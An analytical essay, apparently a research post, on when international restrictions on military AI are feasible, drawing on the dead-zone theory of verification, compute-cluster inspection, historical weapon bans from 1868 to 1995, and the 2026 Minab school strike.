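Their second property is integration, meaning breadth of use. They assess how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap each additional unit is, scoring military and civilian use separately. Integration differs from dependence because an army might use a technology everywhere and still be able to replace it quickly.

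Breadth matters because inspectors learn about more than what they came to inspect. A visit to a drone factory might confirm that it makes no armed drones, but it could also reveal weaknesses in military drones that share the same parts. It might show an enemy which factories to bomb, or give a competitor valuable trade secrets. Nuclear plants are more isolated, so inspecting them reveals relatively little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

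An example shows how the two properties interact. Suppose an agreement gives a government 100 units of security, and each inspection reduces that security by one unit for every other system that shares the inspected technology. If detecting cheating takes 20 inspections, the agreement is worth having only while fewer than five other systems share the technology. If satellites can detect cheating without any inspections, the number of other systems doesn't matter.

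To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They checked it against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. They then scored each technology as high or low on each property, using a written codebook, and examined whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. Counting the agreements in their list produces this pattern:

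| Military and civilian versions | Breadth of use | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles, and biological technology since 1953. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification procedures. Overall, they rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

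The second row is evidence against the view that wide military use rules out restriction. It includes artillery, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, which armies had used for decades when the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited their numbers. But an agreement can count as a restriction even if it achieves little. Three of the 16 episodes involve terms imposed on defeated countries, and a cap on tanks still lets armies keep many of them.

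The dead zone rests on only five episodes, and the summary of results mentions no attempt to negotiate over motor vehicles. The classification also looks inconsistent. Vaynman and Volpe score both chemical and modern biological technology as hard to distinguish, with narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet they put biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology, which has an intrusive inspection regime, in the row above. Moving chemical technology down would put a verified ban in the dead zone, while moving biological technology up would make it a narrow military technology whose ban lacks the inspections their theory predicts.

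Their history of rockets and satellites is more relevant to timing. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger, so each side could tell them apart from a distance. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles they had already fielded.

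Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to restrict as satellites developed. Early satellites had few uses, and American officials expected to be able to spot an orbiting bomb, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspection system. In the 1970s, armies and businesses came to use satellites for many more purposes, and spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that inspections strict enough to verify a ban could disclose too much about American space systems.

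Other things also changed in those years, including relations between the superpowers and the quality of spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that US intelligence stressed the visible differences between the rockets in a 1971 estimate, and that the anti-satellite talks had stalled over verification before relations collapsed in late 1979. If they are right, restricting a technology can become easier or harder after it is fielded, depending on how it develops.

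### A window that inspection could close

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The features that make an AI system military are mostly hidden in its software, and they expect both armed forces and businesses to use AI in a growing number of other technologies. If AI spreads this way, inspecting it will reveal more each year, so their theory also predicts a closing window.

A government could be willing to give up an autonomous weapon and still refuse to admit inspectors, because its air defences run on related software. Sunk costs play no part in that refusal, and low switching costs or maintaining manual skills wouldn't overcome it. The government would need to isolate the weapon from its other systems, or find a way for inspectors to check it without seeing much else. Knowing how many other military systems share the weapon's code and sites would help in judging how far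 this window had closed.

This kind of window could reopen if verification improved. Lamberth and Scharre mention software checks that might confirm how a program behaves without revealing its contents, and hardware that would prevent an army from changing approved code. They also consider continuous monitoring, but warn that it could backfire if monitors reported a routine software update just before a war as a violation.

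The forecast for AI as a whole also goes beyond the historical evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely support or improve weapons, such as electricity and communications, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. They say most of the excluded technologies would have fallen into the dead zone, but that states had little reason to limit them. Their list of weapons is a reasonably good match for an autonomous drone but not for AI in general.

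They suggest that states might do better to restrict visible conduct, such as attacks, rather than possession. For instance, states could check compliance with a rule on how autonomous ships behave near other vessels without reading the ships' code. But they could respond only after the damage is done. Observation also wouldn't be enough to verify every rule, because a shot looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Crootof notes conflicting reports about whether a South Korean sentry gun could operate autonomously.

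### Inspecting computing clusters

Training the most capable AI models takes large clusters of specialised chips, so inspectors would at least have something physical to count. Lamberth and Scharre argued in 2023 that chip controls could work even if some chips got past them, because a violator would need so many.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why physical evidence is valuable. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable test, because methods for interpreting models' internal workings don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

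Whether clusters fall into the dead zone probably depends on what a treaty restricts. If it limited cluster size, inspectors could count chips and perhaps measure electricity use without looking at any models, although a state might try to divide the work among several smaller sites. If it prohibited training models for autonomous weapons, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were used for. The same cluster might train a commercial chatbot one month and a targeting system the next, and the evidence needed to tell them apart could reveal sensitive details of both.

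A size limit is therefore easier to check. But like a ban on all small armed drones, it would restrict a lot of civilian work that nobody considers dangerous, so governments would be reluctant to accept it.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime, they see a use for measures that build confidence through openness about military AI research. But waiting could make a limit on computing clusters less effective. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same rate applied to a dangerous capability, a training run that needed 16,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years. To keep up, the limit would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and inspectors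 would have to visit many more.

Running a trained model also takes much less computing than training it, and people can copy the model. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023 despite the company's attempts to limit access. Inspecting large clusters can therefore help prevent developers from creating a capability, but it can do little once a model with that capability has spread.

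## The case for waiting until harm can be seen

People who favour waiting doubt that governments can decide what to forbid before a capability spreads, when they still know little about it. They argue that until a weapon has visibly harmed someone, few governments will feel pressure to act, and those that do will probably forbid the wrong thing. On this view, the window for restriction opens only when people see what the weapon does, even if armies have already adopted it.

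### Mahan's objection

The argument goes back at least to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates considered banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Only the United States voted against the ban, although Britain supported it only on the condition that the vote be unanimous. In *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900), the American delegate Frederick Holls recorded the objections of his colleague, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan.

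Mahan said that nobody had a gas shell in practical use or had tested one properly, so delegates couldn't know whether the shells would be decisive, or whether they would injure men more than was needed to disable them. Once somebody had produced a working shell, "then, and not before, will men be able to vote intelligently". He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel as well, and armed forces now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to forbid armies to choke men with gas while letting navies sink a warship at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to drown.

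Only part of this is an argument for waiting. Experiments could show how badly gas injures people, but they couldn't settle the comparison with drowning, which is a reason against banning gas shells at any time. The American delegates had also said early in the talks that they didn't think limits on military inventions helped peace. Mahan might well have voted no even with all the evidence he asked for.

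The evidence came in the First World War, when both sides used gas. Roos (2021) dates the first successful attack to 22 April 1915, when German forces released gas at Ypres. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, cites official British figures of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3%, died. Advocates of chemical warfare used numbers like these to argue that gas was the more humane weapon. A 1935 American article put the death rate at 2% for gas casualties, compared with 24% for US soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel.

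States prohibited the use of gas in 1925, which fits the idea that visible harm makes restriction possible. But people who had all seen the First World War still disagreed about whether gas was cruel. Casualty figures couldn't settle whether slow suffocation is worse than a higher chance of being killed by shrapnel.

### Rules that miss their target

An early rule may also cover the wrong things. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, which most of the other states accepted in 1899, applied to projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread gas. The chlorine at Ypres came from cylinders, and most later gas shells also carried high explosive, so a lawyer could argue that neither broke the rule. The declaration also stopped binding all states in a war once a state that had not accepted it joined the fighting.

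In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), Matthijs Maas warned against "jumping the gun" with rules for technologies that people wrongly thought were imminent. He also worried about rules that are too narrow. Much of the debate on military AI concerns human control over autonomous weapons, and he thought new military uses of AI could fall outside rules on that subject. New capabilities may fit none of the law's categories. They may also change the risks, or what governments want, so that a rule stops working even though its wording still applies.

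Maas doesn't conclude that governments should wait. In his 2025 book, according to the review *Architecture Without an Architect?*, he rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is either too speculative or too inevitable for anyone to make useful decisions now. He wants rules that can cope with changes in technology, law and politics.

A short rule may be easier to extend to new weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas is about 350 words long, and states applied it to new weapons for five decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s is more than 200 pages long, and its members needed a formal amendment to cover novichok nerve agents. Uncertainty about the technology therefore seems to be a better argument for short, broad rules than for having no rules. But armies would also have to give up more under a broad rule, such as a ban on all armed small drones, so fewer governments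 may accept one.

### The American case against an early ban

In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, made a detailed case against an early ban. He argued that a careless definition would also ban autonomous functions that armed forces had used for years. For example, a sea mine can recognise the sound of an enemy submarine, and a ship's guns can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react.

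Ford thought human control was a matter of degree. Even a pilot who decides when to fire relies on software to sort the sensor data, most of which the pilot can't check. He argued that the judgement people exercise when they design and deploy a weapon may matter more than their control at the moment it fires. He also thought autonomous attacks could be acceptable where there are few civilians, such as in a desert tank battle or between underwater vehicles. He thought testing should determine whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians. The United States already reviewed each new weapon's legality before deploying it.

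Waiting would help with some of these objections, because tests can measure error rates and experience with real systems might produce a better definition. But Ford also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, because inspectors would have to understand a weapon's software. The software won't be any easier to inspect after the weapon has killed civilians, so this objection, like Mahan's point about drowning, is an argument against a ban at any time.

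Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could save civilian lives. The peace researcher Neil Renic described their reasoning in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Machines, they argue, might strike more precisely and wouldn't share the human tendency to violent excess. If they are right, an early ban would lead to deaths that nobody could count, because the safer weapon would never exist.

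Greater precision doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose human planners pick the wrong building once in 100 strikes and an AI system does so once in 200. If the system also lets an army carry out 300 strikes in the time that 100 used to take, the expected number of wrong buildings rises from 1 to 1.5. Nearby civilians would be worse off even though tests would show that the system was more accurate. Researchers would need data from actual campaigns to find out whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in strikes, and armies seldom publish such data.

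The US position has since moved beyond opposition to an early ban. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2025 promise of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European think tank ECDPM, attributes this to their rivalry, with neither power willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of caution. Ford's arguments hardly explain the refusal, since a government that only wanted better evidence before accepting a ban could still have signed a non-binding declaration.

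### How shock creates an opening

Renic uses the word "shock" for the outrage people feel when they see what a weapon or practice does. Officials and the public may then consider limits they would otherwise have dismissed. Campaigners still need a receptive audience and a remedy that is appropriate and practical. Landmines were no more harmful to civilians in the 1990s than before, but by then people cared more about protecting individuals in war, so the same injuries caused more outrage.

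This supports waiting up to a point, but Renic thinks campaigners can also create shock before a weapon has hurt anyone. They can compare the weapon to an older one, as the Red Cross did with blinding lasers and the gas of the First World War. If a weapon has no close precedent, they can forecast the harm and ask people to imagine it.

Attempts to create shock can easily backfire. Renic thinks warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbour" sounded fanciful and so made people complacent about real cyber risks. Campaigners chose the phrase "killer robots" to get attention, and the legal scholar Chris Jenks accused them of generating a moral panic. Ford opened his paper by complaining about comparisons to the *Terminator* films, so the imagery at least gave an opponent something easy to attack.

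Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, are more confident that fear of future harm can move governments to act. They cite nuclear arms control and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Neither example shows that anticipating harm is enough. People who feared nuclear war knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the United States gave up biological weapons partly because it expected them to be of little use on the battlefield.

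In his ICRC post, Renic suggested that the best time to act is just before a weapon is ready for battle. Earlier than that, governments tend to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Once an army has used the weapon and benefited from it, others will want it too. This would leave governments only a short time to act.

That moment has probably passed for autonomous weapons in general, if the drones near Bakhmut did choose their own targets. Even when a weapon is close to use, states don't always agree to restrict it. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* describes a vote on automatic rifles, which were well known by 1899 but which no country had adopted. Nine states wanted to prohibit them, six were opposed and six abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favour. The delegates left the question for governments to study. The other great powers had warning, but they were unwilling to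 give up a more efficient weapon.

### Rules that fail the first time

Defenders of early restriction also reply that a failed rule can become a template for a better one. Diplomats and lawyers build new law from old law, and a weapon that states have once agreed to limit tends to stay on the agenda. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that the norm against gas survived the First World War because the 1899 conference had already made gas a subject of international law. Similarly, years of unsuccessful talks on autonomous weapons may leave behind definitions and standards of human control that governments can use if a disaster changes their minds.

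It is plausible that failed early rules lay the groundwork for later ones, but this is hard to test. If every failed rule counts as groundwork, no failure can count against acting early. Researchers would have to compare weapons that had an early rule with similar weapons that had none, and there are few good pairs. The later rule can also take decades. States banned bombing from balloons in 1899 and didn't agree on general rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

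Still, waiting is harder to justify if governments can try twice. Suppose an early treaty has a 30% chance of adoption and, because it is badly aimed, would prevent only half the harm. A later treaty, drafted with better evidence, would prevent 90%. If governments get only one attempt, the early treaty prevents 15% of the harm on average, so waiting is better if the later treaty has more than about a 17% chance of adoption. If they can try again after an early failure, and that failure doesn't change the later treaty's chances, waiting is better only if those chances exceed about 56%. Counting the people harmed in the meantime would raise that threshold further.

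The second calculation assumes that an early failure doesn't change the odds of succeeding later. Those odds would improve if failed rules serve as templates, making the case for trying early even stronger, but they would get worse if campaigners exaggerate and lose credibility. The calculation also assumes that a badly aimed treaty, once adopted, blocks a better one. If governments can amend the treaty, there is less reason to wait.

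### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began striking the country. Wan and colleagues report that Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) gave a figure of about 120 children. These figures are compatible, and the more important disagreement is over the cause.

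Wan and colleagues rely on a Military Times investigation that blamed stale data in the Maven Smart System. The data still marked the site as a military compound, although it had been a civilian institution for over a decade. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials also blamed ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

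Palantir's denial and the Military Times account could both be true. Software can work as its designers intended and still pass on a wrong record, and the same record could have misled a planner using paper files. To blame AI for the deaths, an investigator would have to show that it removed a check that would otherwise have caught the mistake. The pace of the campaign makes this plausible. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. But many teams may have been working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

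Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

Waiting for visible harm is a problem when AI's part in that harm is hard to establish. Doctors could recognise a gas injury, and everybody knew which weapon had caused it. At Minab the harm was visible within hours, but nine months later the public still couldn't tell how much AI had contributed, and the armed force responsible held most of the evidence. Governments that wait for proof may therefore depend on evidence that a defence ministry doesn't want to publish.

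If a person approved the target, the ban on autonomous weapon systems that campaigners had ready would also not have applied to the strike. Maas had warned in 2019 that rules about such weapons could miss other dangerous uses of military AI, and the Minab strike may be an example. A rule for this case would have to cover the software that recommends targets, perhaps by requiring someone to check the age of the data before each strike.

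No international restriction had followed by July, when Kritski and Almeida wrote that there was still no global control on autonomous weapons. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in May, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just called for a ban on "killer robots". Kritski and Almeida do not link either event to the school. Meanwhile, use of Maven continued to grow.

Supporters of waiting can fairly answer that a few months is very little time for a treaty. The campaign against landmines, which Watts dated from about 1970, did not produce its treaty until 1997. A campaign that began with Minab and took as long would succeed in 2053.

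## Weapons restricted before they were widely used

States have seldom restricted a weapon early, so the main cases can be discussed one at a time. In some cases, a few armies had already issued or tested the weapon, but hardly any relied on it. Most of these restrictions have lasted, possibly because states acted in time or because they chose weapons they didn't much need. The cases differ enough to help distinguish between these explanations.

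### Explosive bullets

In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a treaty introduction on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria also developed explosive bullets, and the British army adopted one. By 1867 there was a version that also exploded in soft targets, such as people and horses.

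The Russian army at first gave each soldier only ten explosive bullets and set rules for their use, but the government feared that soldiers would fire them at people in the heat of battle. Although Russia had already issued the bullets when it proposed a ban in May 1868, the ban still counts as early because no army used them on a large scale.

Military experts expected explosive bullets to make infantry much deadlier without the expense of new rifles. Russia may have wanted a ban partly to stop its rivals from adopting them. Britain was wary of any general limit on new weapons because, with a small army and a lot of industry, it would lose more than other powers. When Prussia asked for wider talks on other weapons, possibly to defeat the proposed ban, Britain at first refused to attend. It later came to St Petersburg, but only to discuss explosive bullets.

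Russia wanted to keep using explosive bullets against ammunition wagons. Allowing this would have meant either banning only those that burst in soft targets or trusting selected troops to fire the bullets only at equipment, and neither seemed realistic. The delegates instead banned all explosive projectiles under 400 grams, a limit they chose to separate bullets from artillery shells.

Nineteen states, most of them European, joined the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (ICRC). It applied only to wars between them, and stopped applying once an outsider joined either side. Britain had insisted on such limits, which left it free to fire explosive bullets at people in Asia and Africa. Exempting most of the world suggests that the parties were not concerned only with suffering. The Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers, had no such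 clause.

Some people claimed that armies broke the ban on explosive bullets in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and again in South Africa a decade later, but the bullets never became standard infantry ammunition. Major General John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, reviewed the ban before the Hague conference of 1899 and thought it had lasted because the bullets had never become an important part of tactics. He may well have been right, but the ban could also be one reason they never became important.

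The rule has since become narrower. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) describes the current version, which binds all states as customary law, meaning law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. It forbids shooting people with bullets that explode inside the human body, whatever the bullet's weight. This is close to what Russia wanted in 1868, and it depends on the distinction between people and equipment that the delegates had thought soldiers couldn't keep to. States can still argue over which bullets it covers. For example, the US military complained in a legal review of one .50-calibre round that the Red Cross was wrong to call it an exploding bullet.

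### Expanding bullets

In 1874, at a conference in Brussels, Sweden proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets, which tend to flatten when they hit flesh. The Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used soft lead and that switching to harder bullets would be too expensive. The conference settled for a general statement against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, in a declaration that never came into force. People who favour early restriction would predict this outcome, since armies had already adopted the bullets.

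By 1899 most European armies had little to lose from a ban on expanding bullets. They had bought new rifles that fired smaller, faster bullets with a hard metal jacket, which kept their shape better than bare lead. Britain was the exception. After a campaign on India's north-west frontier in 1895, veterans complained that the new bullets didn't stop determined attackers, so the British made bullets with an opening in the jacket that let the lead inside expand. The best known came from a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta.

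The proposal at The Hague therefore came before almost any country except Britain had adopted expanding bullets. Other governments could claim a humanitarian success while giving up little, and some were probably pleased to take a useful weapon away from a rival. Over the objections of Britain and the United States, they agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". They also presented the new rule as following from the 1868 rule, which is how defenders of early bans say precedents work.

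Ardagh, a British delegate, told the conference that his country needed the bullets for colonial wars, where he claimed "savage" opponents kept charging after an ordinary bullet had hit them. But the new declaration, like the old one, covered only wars between its parties, so Britain could have signed it and kept using expanding bullets in the colonies. Ardagh later wrote that he would have accepted the rule if he had been sure that the standard British bullet was good enough for a European war. He also avoided telling the conference that Britain was making expanding bullets at home.

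Britain reversed its position on expanding bullets within eight years. It went back to fully jacketed bullets during the Boer War of 1899–1902, and by 1907 it had given up its plans for expanding ones. UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records that Britain joined the declaration against them on 30 August 1907. British officers still worried about facing an enemy with better bullets, and advised signing only if everyone else did. The government cared more about its reputation, and a new Liberal cabinet wanted to be seen as supporting arms control.

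*The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) reviewed the declaration's first century and found that states had widely kept to it. The United States never joined, and its military manual treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if their makers intend them to cause needless injury. The ban has survived even though the bullets are easy to make and useful enough for some purposes that police forces regularly use them.

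The sequence from 1874 to 1907 supports the view that adoption makes restriction harder, but it also suggests that restriction can become possible again if the next generation of equipment doesn't need what people want to ban. Armies refused to give up soft lead while they depended on it. Once they had replaced it for reasons unrelated to humanitarian concerns, they were willing to ban it.

### Bombing from balloons

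Armies had used balloons in war on a small scale before 1899, but powered aeroplanes didn't exist yet. The delegates at The Hague were so unsure of what they were regulating that they discussed kites as well as balloons.

Few governments expected to gain much from bombing in the near future. Ardagh thought it might save lives, arguing that most deaths in the siege of Paris in 1870–71 came from hunger and that accurate bombing from the air could have made the city surrender sooner. Other delegates disliked the idea of explosives falling from the sky, but expected somebody to build a more accurate, steerable airship before long. They therefore agreed to a ban of only five years, after which they could reconsider it.

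The ban covered explosives launched from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature", which arguably included aeroplanes (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). The Dutch government's list of parties, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, dates the ban from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Japan ratified it, but Britain did not.

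When states met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in flight and no longer wanted a ban. Britain now supported one because it had begun to fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewed declaration, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so the ban is formally still in force.

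Four years later, in November 1911, an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aircraft, in Libya during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Italy had accepted the first ban, which had expired, but had not signed the second. Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows that the Ottomans had signed the second but never ratified it. The declaration covered only wars between its parties, so it would not have protected the Ottomans even if Italy had joined. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

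The 1899 ban on attacks from aircraft is the clearest case of rising military value undoing an early restriction. States could hardly have acted much earlier, the rule was simple, and nearly all the major powers accepted it. Over the next eight years, aircraft became more promising as weapons, and the states that led in building them stopped supporting the ban. In 1910, the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed the 1899 agreement largely to the lack of progress in using aircraft to attack. Military value can also increase support for a restriction, because a state that expects to lose from a new weapon has a reason to want it banned. Britain changed its policy for this reason, but too few states were in its position in 1907 to sustain the ban.

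The expiry date made the balloon ban easier to abandon, because France and Germany could let it run out instead of withdrawing in public, which would have been more embarrassing. But a permanent ban probably wouldn't have lasted much longer. It would presumably have had the same terms as the declaration on expanding bullets, agreed at the same conference, which let any state leave on a year's notice and stopped applying if a state outside the agreement joined the war. The permanent ban on gas shells didn't prevent gas warfare in 1915.

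In 1926 and 1927, League of Nations delegates trying to limit air power disagreed about how to measure an air force, according to Ford's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021). Some wanted to count engine horsepower, others the weight that aircraft could lift or the number of personnel, and each country preferred the measure that suited its own forces. They also disagreed over civil aviation, because a country with many civilian aircraft could convert some of them for war. A few years later the United States proposed abolishing all bombers, and the proposal failed partly for the same reason.

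By then, aircraft were both militarily valuable and widely used by civilians, so it is hard to tell whether military value or civilian use did more to prevent an agreement. Civil aviation hardly existed in 1907, so the failure that year is better evidence about the effect of military value.

The outcome also depended on how the technology developed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer study behind their scheme of desirability and feasibility, Scharre and Lamberth point out that the delegates of 1899 didn't foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attack. They think limits on bombing might have been more successful if air defences had been more effective. Nobody in 1899 could have known how effective air defences would be, so it was reasonable to review the ban after five years, but this meant that the review took place just as the weapon was becoming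 attractive.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1990s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Laser weapons designed to blind enemy soldiers were still under development, including in a United States research programme.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons at an international Red Cross conference in 1986 and raised the subject at the United Nations soon afterwards. They made little progress because most governments didn't know about the research and regarded the weapons as science fiction. The Red Cross then held a series of expert meetings, and later won support from Human Rights Watch and organisations that work with blind people. Campaigners argued that the blindness was untreatable and caused severe psychological damage, and that no state still blinded people as a punishment, although many still used the death penalty.

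In early 1995, sellers advertised two types of laser weapon that could blind people. This helped the campaign for a ban, because ministries that had thought the danger remote began to take it seriously. Under pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, the US Department of Defense reversed its position and cancelled its programme shortly before the next round of talks. In October 1995, states added a protocol banning blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

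Under the CCW's consensus rule, continued American opposition could have prevented the protocol. The laser case suggests that states can still adopt a restriction under this rule if those developing the weapon can be persuaded that they don't need it.

The protocol bans lasers that are meant to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers for aiming and measuring, even though these can cause blindness by accident, and dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well, and attribute much of its success to this narrow scope.

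Timing clearly helped states agree to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, though the ban may also have succeeded because the weapons were of little use. No army had large stocks to destroy or units that had trained with them, and the United States gave up a research programme that had not yet produced standard equipment. If the talks had taken place ten years later, the companies advertising these weapons in 1995 might have had customers who objected.

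However, timing doesn't explain very well why the ban on blinding lasers has lasted. The balloon ban was at least as early, and it collapsed once states saw a use for the weapon. The laser protocol has not faced a similar test. An army that has dazzlers and plenty of other weapons would gain little from breaking the rule, and its own soldiers might then face blinding lasers too.

This explanation has a weakness, since nobody has much experience of using blinding lasers in battle. Governments judged in 1995 that the weapons were of limited value, and the ban has prevented them from finding out whether they were right. Armies may have given up something useful without knowing it. But the judgement was probably correct, because no major power has tried to leave the protocol as France and Germany abandoned the balloon ban.

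The campaign also shows that a proposal can come too early. States had even less to lose by giving up the weapon in 1986 than in 1995, but hardly anyone was interested. The opportunity came in 1995, which fits Renic's advice to act just before a weapon is ready for battle. That moment would have been difficult to predict, and the campaigners were ready for it only because they had been working on the problem for nine years.

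### Orbit, the seabed and the weather

During the Cold War, states agreed to ban some weapons from places where they had not yet deployed them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits fixing them to the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone.

The United States and the Soviet Union were the states best able to build nuclear weapons for orbit or the seabed, and each had reason to worry about what the other might do with them. Neither stood to gain much from these weapons, because both could already attack each other with nuclear missiles on land and in submarines. Giving up these options did not reduce the arsenals they relied on.

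Scharre and Lamberth count both treaties as successes, at least for a time. They give two reasons besides low military value. Only a few countries had the technology, so few had to cooperate. The rules were also clear, because it is easier to agree on no weapons at all in a place than on how many to allow. These reasons could weaken as more countries become able to launch large satellites.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification is a less clear-cut example. It prohibits states from attacking each other by deliberately manipulating natural processes, such as the weather. The United States had already done this in the Vietnam War, when it seeded clouds to increase rainfall over enemy supply routes. The restriction was early only in that other armed forces had not taken up the practice.

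States again gave up little. The convention covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so a small cloud-seeding operation might still be legal. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. This safeguard would be weak for a decisive weapon, but it has been good enough for weather modification, which armies can easily do without because bombing a road works much better than increasing the rain on it.

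### What the cases share apart from being early

In most of these cases, armies still had another way to do the same job. The table lists what they could still use under each restriction.

| Restricted weapon | What armies could still use | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Ordinary bullets and explosive artillery shells | Largely lasted, in a narrower form |
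| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Fully jacketed bullets | Lasted, though the United States never joined |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Artillery, which couldn't reach distant cities | Expired in 1905, and most great powers rejected the renewal |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | Has lasted |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Missiles on land and at sea | Has lasted |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Missiles on land and at sea | Has lasted |
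| Environmental modification, 1977 | Conventional attacks and small-scale cloud seeding | Has lasted |

The only restriction that clearly failed was also the only one on a weapon that came to do something no other weapon could. This fits the view that military value matters more than timing, but seven cases are too few to prove it. It is also easier to recognise a good substitute after a ban has succeeded than before. In 1868, for instance, the inventor of Britain's explosive bullet thought every army was bound to adopt something like it.

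The cases are also weak evidence of how often early restriction works, because they leave out most of the attempts that failed. Prussia proposed wider limits on new weapons in 1868, but states agreed only to a statement of principle, and most of the great powers refused to prohibit automatic rifles in 1899. States seem to have restricted the weapons they could most easily give up. A list of the early bans they agreed to therefore makes acting early look more effective than it is.

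None of the agreements had an inspection system like the one the chemical weapons treaty has today, although the Outer Space Treaty does provide for visits to installations on the moon. The parties could often detect violations without inspections. Army surgeons see what enemy bullets do to their patients, and soldiers blinded by lasers could testify to the attack. Fear of retaliation could then help deter violations. This would work less well for autonomous weapons, since no one can tell from a wound whether a person or a machine chose the target.

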